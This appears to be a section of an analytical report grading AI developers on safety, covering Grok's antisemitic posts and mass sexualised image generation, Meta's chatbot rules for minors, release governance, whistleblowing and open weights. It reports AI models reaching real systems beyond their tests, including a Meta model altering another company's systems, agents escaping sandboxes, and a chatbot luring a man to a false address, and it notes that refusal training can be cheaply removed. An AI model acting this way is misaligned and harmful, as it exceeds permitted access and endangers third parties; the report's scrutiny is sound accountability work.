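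xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and blamed three. They told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. The result, in xAI's words as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, was that Grok became "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

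The instructions were live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on 8 July. xAI deleted some of the posts and temporarily took the chatbot offline. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) carried the company's first public response just after 6 pm, about 19 hours after the update. xAI apologized and gave a full explanation four days after the incident began. JNS reported that xAI had by then removed the faulty code and overhauled the system. Turkey banned Grok the same week, but for insulting its president.

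Few companies publish such a precise account of a failure, with the time, the cause and the lines responsible, but outside evidence suggests that this account is incomplete.

The statement blames old instructions that came back by accident, but xAI had also made a similar change on purpose. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt over the 4 July weekend telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok was already making remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood on 6 July, the day before the update. xAI also revised the public prompt after the incident, which would have been unnecessary if the old code had been the only cause.

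The claim that Grok was copying other users also seems incomplete. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the bigotry itself and kept going while several users argued with it.

xAI also said that the update was independent of the underlying language model. Yet on 12 July, the day after the company posted its apology, Musk complained that the system prompt could not solve the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post quoted by Maginative. The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. The update may well have set off the worst of the behaviour, but an instruction to be engaging and match the tone of a conversation would not make every model praise Hitler. xAI's account therefore explains when the incident happened better than it explains why Grok said what it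 did.

xAI would probably have caught the problem by running the updated system on a few hundred real threads and reading the answers before letting it post. The round-the-clock monitoring team xAI had promised in May should then have noticed the posts within minutes because they were blatant, and it is unclear what the team was doing for 16 hours.

This was the third time in five months that a change to Grok's instructions had gone badly wrong. An employee made the first change without asking anyone, someone bypassed a review to make the second, and the third was an update that apparently went through normal channels. After each incident, xAI seems to have fixed the weakness it had just found without asking who else could change Grok's behaviour, and how.

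### The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav. People used it on pictures of strangers, celebrities and children, asking Grok to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that some of the images of children also showed them being physically harmed.

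There are three main estimates of the scale. The largest is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and is described in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times estimated only images of women, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Bloomberg reported an hourly rate, which the Future of Life Institute cites in its evidence for the Index.

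| Estimate | Period | Kind of image | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 3.0 million | About 11,400 |
| New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
| Bloomberg | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 160,000 | About 6,700 |

The estimates agree fairly well, given that they cover different periods and use different definitions. Nobody disputes that Grok was producing thousands of these images an hour.

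CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period and classified them with the help of AI. It judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, and applied that share to all 4.6 million. Its best-known figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is less certain. That figure is based on only about 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. The classification adds more doubt because it relied on guessing ages from appearance.

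CCDH also did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some of the three million may be pictures that adults made of themselves. CCDH counted 23,000 sexualised images of people who were likely to be children. Vergnolle calls these child sexual abuse material, but not all of them are necessarily illegal. These are good reasons to be careful with the exact number, but they don't make the incident much less serious, since even a tenth of that number would be appalling.

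X first responded on 4 January by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it restricted the feature to paying users. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists then found that the standalone Grok app would still make such images, which people could post on X. CCDH reported that 29% of the sexualised images of minors it had identified were still accessible in mid-January.

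The company had stopped the antisemitic posts in July 2025 within 16 hours, but this time it took 16 days to introduce technical limits, which covered only part of the product. The time needed to build better filters doesn't explain the delay, because the company could have switched the feature off while it built them. Restricting the feature to subscribers probably reduced the number of images, but it also meant that the company was selling access to a tool it knew people were abusing.

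It is hard to call this a malfunction. xAI had already launched a "spicy" mode for sexual content in its image and video generator, and then chose to let people edit strangers' photographs and publish the results. Any tester asked to misuse the feature would have tried to undress someone almost immediately. The obvious controls were a test before launch, a filter against undressing people in uploaded photos, and a much stricter filter for anyone who might be a child, but xAI either lacked these or had ones that did not work.

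Vergnolle found that risk assessment at the platform level was no better. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. None of the three annual reports X had produced under that law assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported that Devin Kim, a former engineer, has since sued over being fired after raising safety concerns.

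xAI's safety framework would not have helped, because it did not cover this kind of harm. xAI could have followed it perfectly and still released this feature.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still available on Grok's platform. This suggests that xAI had not cleaned up properly after the scandal. It does not prove that the January filters had stopped working, because hosting an image is a different failure from generating a new one.

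### Regulators and lawsuits over the images

By early December 2026, almost a year after the images appeared, neither the British nor the EU regulator had reached a decision.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation into X's use of Grok |
| 3 February | Ofcom concludes that xAI is outside its jurisdiction in this case |
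| February and March | Ofcom tests X and Grok with its own accounts |
| March | Three teenagers file a class action against xAI |
| July | A British MP asks the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content |
| Early December | The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect |

Ofcom, the UK regulator, is investigating X as a platform on which people share content. But it found that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, which makes the model and runs the standalone app (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). People could still make the images in that app after X introduced its restrictions.

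When Ofcom narrowed the case in October, it set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom explains in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes open pornography on X, and that X fixed the fault when told. The fault was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom is still examining X's duties on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It can fine X £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but would first have to issue provisional findings and let X respond.

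*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission will assess whether X properly evaluated and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. Vergnolle argues that X did not, because Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, and X left it out of every risk report. The Commission may agree, though Vergnolle also says the US administration is pressing Europe hard to enforce the law less strictly. Vergnolle doubts that new rules such as the nudification ban are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones.

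The private cases could set important precedents. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, wants the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes her case as a test of an AI company's liability for what its model produces. The teenagers allege that people used Grok to turn their photos into abuse material. Plaintiffs have also accused xAI of training its model on such material and of omitting standard safeguards. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. xAI's poor record on the images doesn't depend on these allegations and suspicions.

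### Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which drew on the Reuters story. One example of an acceptable reply described an eight-year-old as a "work of art", according to The Decoder (2025). The rules also let chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

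The fault here was in Meta's policy. A chatbot that flirted with a child would have been following the rules, so it would have passed a test of whether it followed them. The approval process should have caught this, but Meta's legal and policy staff had approved the policy.

Meta changed the rules quickly once they became public. Senator Markey's office stressed that Meta had not changed them earlier, although Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots in September 2023. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers.

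The document shows what Meta permitted but not how often it happened, so its effects are hard to compare with those of the Grok images. PC Gamer recounts that Reuters also reported the death of a cognitively impaired man who fell accidentally while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had flirted with him, pretended to be a real woman, and invited him to a false address.

Court filings unsealed in January 2026 made the affair look worse for Meta's leadership. New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Zuckerberg personally approved minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbot companions despite repeated warnings from Meta's integrity staff. Meta called this a false picture based on "cherrypicking". If the allegation is true, the integrity staff were working as a safety control, and Zuckerberg overruled them.

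### The $375 million verdict

In the same attorney general's case, a jury in Santa Fe found in March 2026 that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, the largest figure in Meta's record. Meta said it would appeal.

The jury based the sum on 37,500 New Mexico users, a quarter of the state's teenagers, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, $375 million corresponds to 75,000 violations, or two for each user. Prosecutors had asked for $2.2 billion. DW reported that one juror told reporters the jury compromised on the number of teenagers but wanted the maximum penalty for each violation. The total therefore reflects the state's penalty cap and a negotiated number of teenagers, and is a poor measure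 of how much harm Meta did.

The case was also mainly about social media. Prosecutors argued that Meta's algorithms promoted harmful material to keep children on its apps, according to CBS News. KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026) reported that in the second phase, before a judge, the state planned to seek limits on autoplay, notifications during school and sleep hours, and the time minors could spend on the platforms. Before the trial, Meta had asked the court to bar any mention of AI chatbots.

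The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists the verdict under an indicator it defines as covering incidents involving a company's AI products. The algorithms that choose what people see on Instagram use machine learning, but they are a different technology from the models the Index is supposed to assess, with different risks and controls. The verdict is fair evidence of how Meta's leaders have weighed children's safety against engagement, but it is almost worthless as evidence about the safety of Muse Spark. The chatbot rules are a much better reason to lower Meta's score.

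### The Meta model that broke into a company's systems

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed to CNN that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, which ran the test, had misconfigured the environment and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in a real service. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems.

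The basic failure was that the test was not isolated from the internet. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which such tests are supposed to run. An escape would have meant defeating a safeguard, whereas a model that attacks a computer during a hacking exercise may only be doing what the testers asked.

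Meta could easily have guarded against the mistake by having someone check before each test whether the environment could reach an outside website, and by setting an alarm to stop the test if the model connected to one. Meta was still responsible for its own model after hiring Irregular. In the letter to Zuckerberg, Blunt Rochester called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

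It is difficult to judge how quickly Meta acted because it didn't say when the breach took place or when it found out. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, noted that the news came out through The Information rather than an announcement by Meta, a day after the company launched its first coding agent.

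But higher-rated companies had incidents of the same kind, and some were worse. OpenAI's agents used an unknown vulnerability to escape their sandbox in July, and their attack on Hugging Face lasted five days. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google learned of this in July and said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it detected that the target was real. Meta has not said whether its own model detected that its target was real.

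Anthropic handled its incidents best. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs and publish its findings in detail, although the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for months. Meta disclosed far less than Anthropic, but did so sooner than Google. Meta's incident is therefore a poor reason to rank it below the leaders on containment, though a fair reason to criticise its openness. xAI was not among the four developers that had disclosed such a breach by September. It may have had none, or it may not have looked as hard.

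### Serious incidents at higher-rated developers

The deadliest incidents on the Future of Life Institute's list involve OpenAI and Google, not xAI or Meta. Before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. OpenAI allegedly rejected the advice and only banned the account, and the attacker opened another. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over a teenager's suicide and a fatal overdose, and Google faces one over the suicide of a man who had become attached to Gemini.

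Anthropic's record includes a hacking campaign against about thirty targets in which, the company says, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude. Press reports have suggested that the US military may have used Claude in choosing targets before a strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military's investigation was still open when the Institute collected its evidence.

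Yet in the Current Harms domain Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F. Part of the gap is easy to defend. It is often unclear how much a chatbot contributed to a killing or a suicide, and the person might have done the same without it. Grok's role in the image cases is not in doubt, because the images were themselves the harm and xAI's product made them on request. ChatGPT also has so many users that some of them will inevitably do terrible things.

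The companies also responded differently. Anthropic detected the hacking campaign itself, banned the accounts and published a report. OpenAI at first defended its decision on Tumbler Ridge, then apologised and changed its rules for contacting the police. X first blamed its users and took another ten days to introduce technical limits.

The case for putting Meta far below OpenAI is weaker. At both companies, employees reportedly warned of a danger and their superiors overruled them. Meta permitted sensual chats with children in writing, which is worse than anything comparable in OpenAI's record, but OpenAI's alleged mistake may have done more harm. A reader who judged the two companies only on their AI incidents could reasonably rank them close together.

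### Offensive speech and the control of severe risks

Racist posts, such as a chatbot's praise of Hitler, are mostly a problem of tone and training, and they don't make the chatbot any better at designing a virus. Help with a biological weapon requires knowledge, which companies use separate filters to withhold. xAI could therefore be careful about weapons even if it is careless about speech, and the improvement in Grok 4.5's biology safeguards is some evidence that it has been careful about weapons.

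The incidents differ in whether the company intended the behaviour. xAI did not want Grok to talk about South Africa in answers about baseball or to call itself MechaHitler. Those incidents are evidence of incompetence, which can also affect how a company handles other subjects. Meta, by contrast, wrote its chatbot rules deliberately, and xAI chose to launch an image editor with few limits and to leave it running. Those decisions show what the leaders were willing to tolerate. They are weaker evidence about severe risks, because a company that tolerates sexual content for commercial reasons has no similar reason to tolerate nerve gas recipes.

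The prompt incidents therefore matter more to catastrophic risk than their modest harm suggests. Whoever bypassed the review in May to insert a political opinion could perhaps have deleted instructions against misuse the same way. xAI now relies less on the prompt to make Grok refuse to help with crimes, so a single edit is less dangerous, but filters and training also need protection from careless or unauthorised changes. xAI's current framework contains very little about who may change them.

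The way xAI found out about its failures is also worrying. In February 2025, users spotted the altered prompt. In July, Grok's account credited "the millions of users on X" with helping the company identify the problem quickly. The images were also visible on a public website. Someone planning an attack with Grok's help would do it in a private conversation, which other users could not see or report.

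## Checking who can stop a release and how objectors are treated

A company can promise in its safety framework to hold back a dangerous model, but someone has to give the order. Suppose a tester finds, two days before a launch, that a model has crossed a threshold. Whether the company responds properly depends on whether the result reaches someone who can postpone the launch, and whether the tester can go over that person's head without losing their job. The company also needs enough testers to find the problem in the first place. Decision rights, staffing and the treatment of objectors therefore affect whether a framework works in practice more directly than its wording does.

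It is hard to check from outside who can stop a release and how a company treats objectors. A framework may name the person who approves releases, but only a real case shows whether that person ever refuses. Companies could easily publish safety staff numbers, but they rarely do. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked for the approximate number of technical safety staff, and of the five companies that answered, only Z.ai gave one ("10+"). Evidence about dissent comes mostly from whistleblowing policies, exit agreements, lawsuits and leaks. This evidence can make a company look worse than it is, because people who sue or leak usually have a grievance, or better, if the company silences its former employees.

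### Who approves a release

The table shows what the Future of Life Institute had recorded about Meta and xAI by June 2026, next to Anthropic, the highest-rated company in the Index.

| | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision on a release | Chief executive | Chief AI Officer | Nobody named |
| Board's role in releases | Sees the decision, must approve it in one special case | Oversees compliance, no stated power over releases | None described |
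| Independent audit of the framework | About once a year, procedures only | None described | None described |
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary for-profit company | Part of SpaceX |
| Quality of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Meta's process for approving releases is clearer than in 2025, when an unnamed "leadership team" decided. A Director of Alignment and Risk now runs the risk assessments and can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. But the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who must approve the launch, and the Institute found nothing that makes the director's objections binding. As Meta's top AI executive, the Chief AI Officer is responsible for both the models' success and their safety.

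The Institute's governance sheet for xAI cites the August 2025 framework, although the December revision was already public. This makes little difference here, because xAI has not named a decision-maker in any version. In practice, Elon Musk can presumably stop any release. One person can act faster than a committee, but this offers no protection when Musk wants to launch.

xAI also gave up a legal commitment. In April 2023 it became a benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. It quietly dropped that status in May 2024, yet was still claiming it in court a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute. The status alone would hardly have stopped a release, but the false claim is a reason to be careful with xAI's descriptions of its own governance.

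xAI is not the only developer whose framework leaves the decision-maker unclear. Google DeepMind's refers to "appropriate" governance bodies without saying which of them decides, and it describes no audit. The panel still graded that framework higher than xAI's, so the missing name cannot explain the whole difference.

Anthropic has more checks, but they also have gaps. A Responsible Scaling Officer must approve releases before the chief executive makes the final decision, and staff can take complaints about that officer to a board member. A trust of five people with no financial stake in the company can appoint a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. However, the Institute could not tell whether the board or the trust can veto a release. Their approval is required only when the case for release relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. The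 outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it made the right decision. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers.

OpenAI has a stronger formal check because a board committee can reverse a release decision. But its executives can reject its safety advisory group's advice.

A company's actions when a launch is at stake are better evidence than any of these rules. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, and only later gave the public a successor with safeguards. xAI kept its image editor running for more than two weeks while people used it to undress strangers in photos.

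### Safety staff and departures at xAI

The only public figure for the size of xAI's safety staff comes from the Washington Post, which reported two or three people for most of 2025. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI, partly because the company skipped the survey that asks about such teams. xAI has since published model cards that report a good deal of testing, so someone must have done that work.

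Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, led both research and safety until he left in February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that six of the twelve founders had gone by then, and that at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. The day after Ba's announcement, Musk told staff that xAI would have four core areas, which were the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents. He added, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Safety was not one of the four areas, and the announcement named no one to replace Ba as head of safety, though xAI may have safety staff within each area.

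The departures and the reorganisation are documented, but the reasons for the departures are disputed. Nolan called the reasons unclear and noted that one founder had left for health reasons and another to start an investment firm. Musk said some people had to go so the company could work faster.

Two former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many colleagues were disillusioned by Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. The other said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and claimed that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

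Both people spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell what either was in a position to see. Taken literally, "zero safety" is wrong, since by then xAI had weapons filters and had published test results. But the complaint fits the scandal over Grok's images, which had peaked weeks earlier. Former employees also complained that xAI was only catching up with its competitors, so safety was probably not everyone's reason for leaving.

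Musk has reportedly replied to such criticism that safety is everyone's job. He has a point, because a separate safety department can be powerless, and the engineers who build a model make many of the decisions that affect its safety. But xAI still needs to say who may stop a launch when colleagues disagree, and it has not done so.

Devin Kim's lawsuit is more specific than the anonymous accounts. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon held a senior role. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's claim to have warned repeatedly that neglecting safety would lead xAI to break the law, for instance by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. The suit alleges that Ba rejected Kim's proposals for safety mechanisms, then abruptly fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.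 xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment.

These are one side's allegations. Kim is seeking damages and now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and curates some of the benchmarks in the Index. But he made the claims under his own name, and he named people and gave dates that a court can check. The suit came six days after the Index's cut-off for evidence, so it cannot have lowered xAI's grade.

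The suit and the anonymous accounts conflict on what Musk wanted. According to Kim, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored his instructions. If so, Ba, who was in charge of both research and safety, was able to fire a critic before the critic reached anyone more senior, and his departure removed part of the problem. But if Musk was the one who wanted fewer restrictions, Ba's departure changed little.

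In October 2026 the New York City Council tried to question the leading developers about safety. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, while SpaceXAI received a subpoena. SpaceXAI missed the first hearing but testified at a second on 16 October, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (CBS News, 2026).

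*New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (Norman-Diamond and Cirrone, 2026) reported that xAI's witness would be a senior manager of government affairs. The title of The Riverdale Press's *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026) quotes Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee. In BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, called the testimony "simply unacceptable". Politicians have reasons to sound tough at such hearings. A government-affairs manager may also know little about how xAI tests its models, but the company could have sent someone better informed.

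### Protection for people who object

Each whistleblowing score in the table is the average of 29 items that the Future of Life Institute rated from 0 to 10. Meta's 4.7 is not far below OpenAI's 5.4 or Google's 5.6. Meta got full marks for the range of people it protects and for covering reports that the company has broken its safety framework. It was also the only company to score above zero for training its staff to use the whistleblowing system.

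Meta scored zero on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. It is still developing a procedure for concerns about AI risk, which will send reports to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thought the Chief AI Officer had approved an unsafe model would therefore be complaining partly to that same officer. The governance team would also see the report, which helps, but a direct line to the board would be better.

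Meta also scored zero on whether it exempts safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements, in which departing employees promise not to criticise the company. Meta has enforced such an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy. After she published a memoir, *Careless People*, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. US labour regulators had earlier found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegally broad.

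This evidence about Meta is documented conduct, unlike most of the evidence about xAI. The case concerns a memoir, not a warning about an AI model, so it doesn't show that Meta would punish a tester who objected to a launch. But an employee who knows about the $50,000 penalty may well stay quiet about other things. The panel was right to give Meta only limited credit for its written policy.

Anthropic promises that non-disparagement clauses will not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns, and the Institute knew of no recent retaliation there. But Anthropic scored 3 out of 10 for how it investigates reports, with zeros for confirming receipt within a week, giving feedback within three months, and allowing appeals. OpenAI scored 6 on investigations. In a disputed case in January 2026, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, and gave sexual discrimination as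 the reason.

xAI's score of 1.0 needs some care, because the Institute gives a zero wherever it has no information. xAI did well on the number of reporting channels and on protecting people who report in good faith, but got nothing for most other items. The Institute based the score on xAI's answers to the Winter 2025 survey, so the panel did have some information about the company's policy. That makes the missing 2026 survey a weaker explanation for xAI's F in Governance & Accountability. The only case in xAI's whistleblowing record at the time was a leak about privacy, after the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train Grok.

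### What state laws require

California's SB 53 gives xAI's employees some protection that the company's framework no longer promises. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They may not retaliate against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Illinois has passed similar rules in SB 315. SB 53 took effect after xAI fired Kim, who is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge.

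These protections are narrow. An engineer who warned that Grok would undress strangers in images might not qualify, because that harm, though serious, is not the kind of catastrophe the laws were written to address.

California, Illinois and New York (where the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027) require large developers to describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding on a release, and the internal governance that makes sure they follow their frameworks. As the Future of Life Institute summarises them, these clauses don't set a particular standard of independence, so Meta could probably comply while leaving the final decision with one executive.

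Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, starting in 2028, to have an independent auditor check each year whether they comply with the law's rules on frameworks. This would fill a gap at both Meta and xAI. But an auditor can only hold a company to what it has promised, and xAI removed most of its specific promises in June 2026.

### The White House accord

A voluntary agreement sets earlier dates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six companies that signed the White House accord on AI in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines, which apply to SpaceX as xAI's owner. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list:

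- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The internal team could be the biggest change for SpaceX, given how little is known about xAI's safety staff. Meta already has teams for preparedness, red teaming and alignment. It has more to gain from the auditor and the board committee, since its framework is weak on audits and board oversight. The promised controls are also relevant to Meta's recent cyber-test breach, because they are meant to stop models from unexpectedly getting into other systems.

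The commitments are easy to meet on paper. A team of two or three people would count. Stan points out that the accord has no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor in December without scheduling the audit. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to delay a release because of them.

In early December, there was little progress by individual companies to judge. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters' report of the meeting in The Jerusalem Post, describes only joint commitments and names no auditor for Meta or SpaceX. When the companies name their auditors, it will matter whether those auditors report to an independent board committee or to the executives who approve releases.

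## Deciding whether releasing open weights should lower a score

If a model on a company's own servers turns out to be dangerous, the company can add filters, restrict access or take the model offline. It can do none of these things to copies of open weights that other people hold. Meta built its reputation in AI on releasing open weights and defends the practice as good for safety. If Meta is right, a safety rating should credit a company for openness rather than mark it down.

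### From Llama to Muse

Meta shared the first Llama only with approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta let almost anyone download its best models.

Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's reasons for releasing open weights in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Some were commercial. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, and he did not want it to depend on a competitor's closed platform. He also argued that openness helps safety because outsiders can examine a model and find its flaws, and because large institutions with the same models and more computing power can hold off smaller groups with bad intentions. He added that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights.

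Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved researchers only, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open |
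| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Open |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Meta now keeps its best model closed and releases the weights of one that is a step or two behind. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta had already launched version 1.3 and the stronger Muse Wonder when Muse Spark Open came out. In September, Meta would not say whether it would open version 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief,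 has said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

Zuckerberg still argues for openness, but now more because it spreads power than because it helps people find flaws. In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. The essay came out the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026).

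This argument fits Meta's practice poorly, because Meta keeps its most capable models to itself, and those confer the most power. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg has even suggested it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the essay, adds that AI for everyone needs enormous data centres, so the plan could concentrate power in a few platforms.

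Meta could reply that releasing a previous-generation model still limits its competitors' lead. That is a reasonable middle position, but taking it means accepting that some models are too risky to release openly, which leaves Meta and its critics disagreeing mainly about which ones.

### What a developer gives up

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four services from which people can download the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can make copies, and the software company Unsloth has already published a converted version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. If Meta found a serious problem, it could ask the services and Unsloth to take the files down, but it couldn't delete the copies on other people's machines.

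Meta also cannot see what people do with those copies. The model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, which leaves Meta with no account to ban and no log to search. Anthropic discovered the hacking campaign that used Claude because the hackers were using Anthropic's service. If they had run an open model on their own hardware, its developer would probably never have known.

Users can also train the model to stop refusing. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 30 minutes. A model as large as Muse Spark Open needs far more hardware, but people can rent it. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, and on the same day it pointed developers to software for training the model further. That software works equally well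 for adapting the model to legal or medical work, for example, and for removing refusals.

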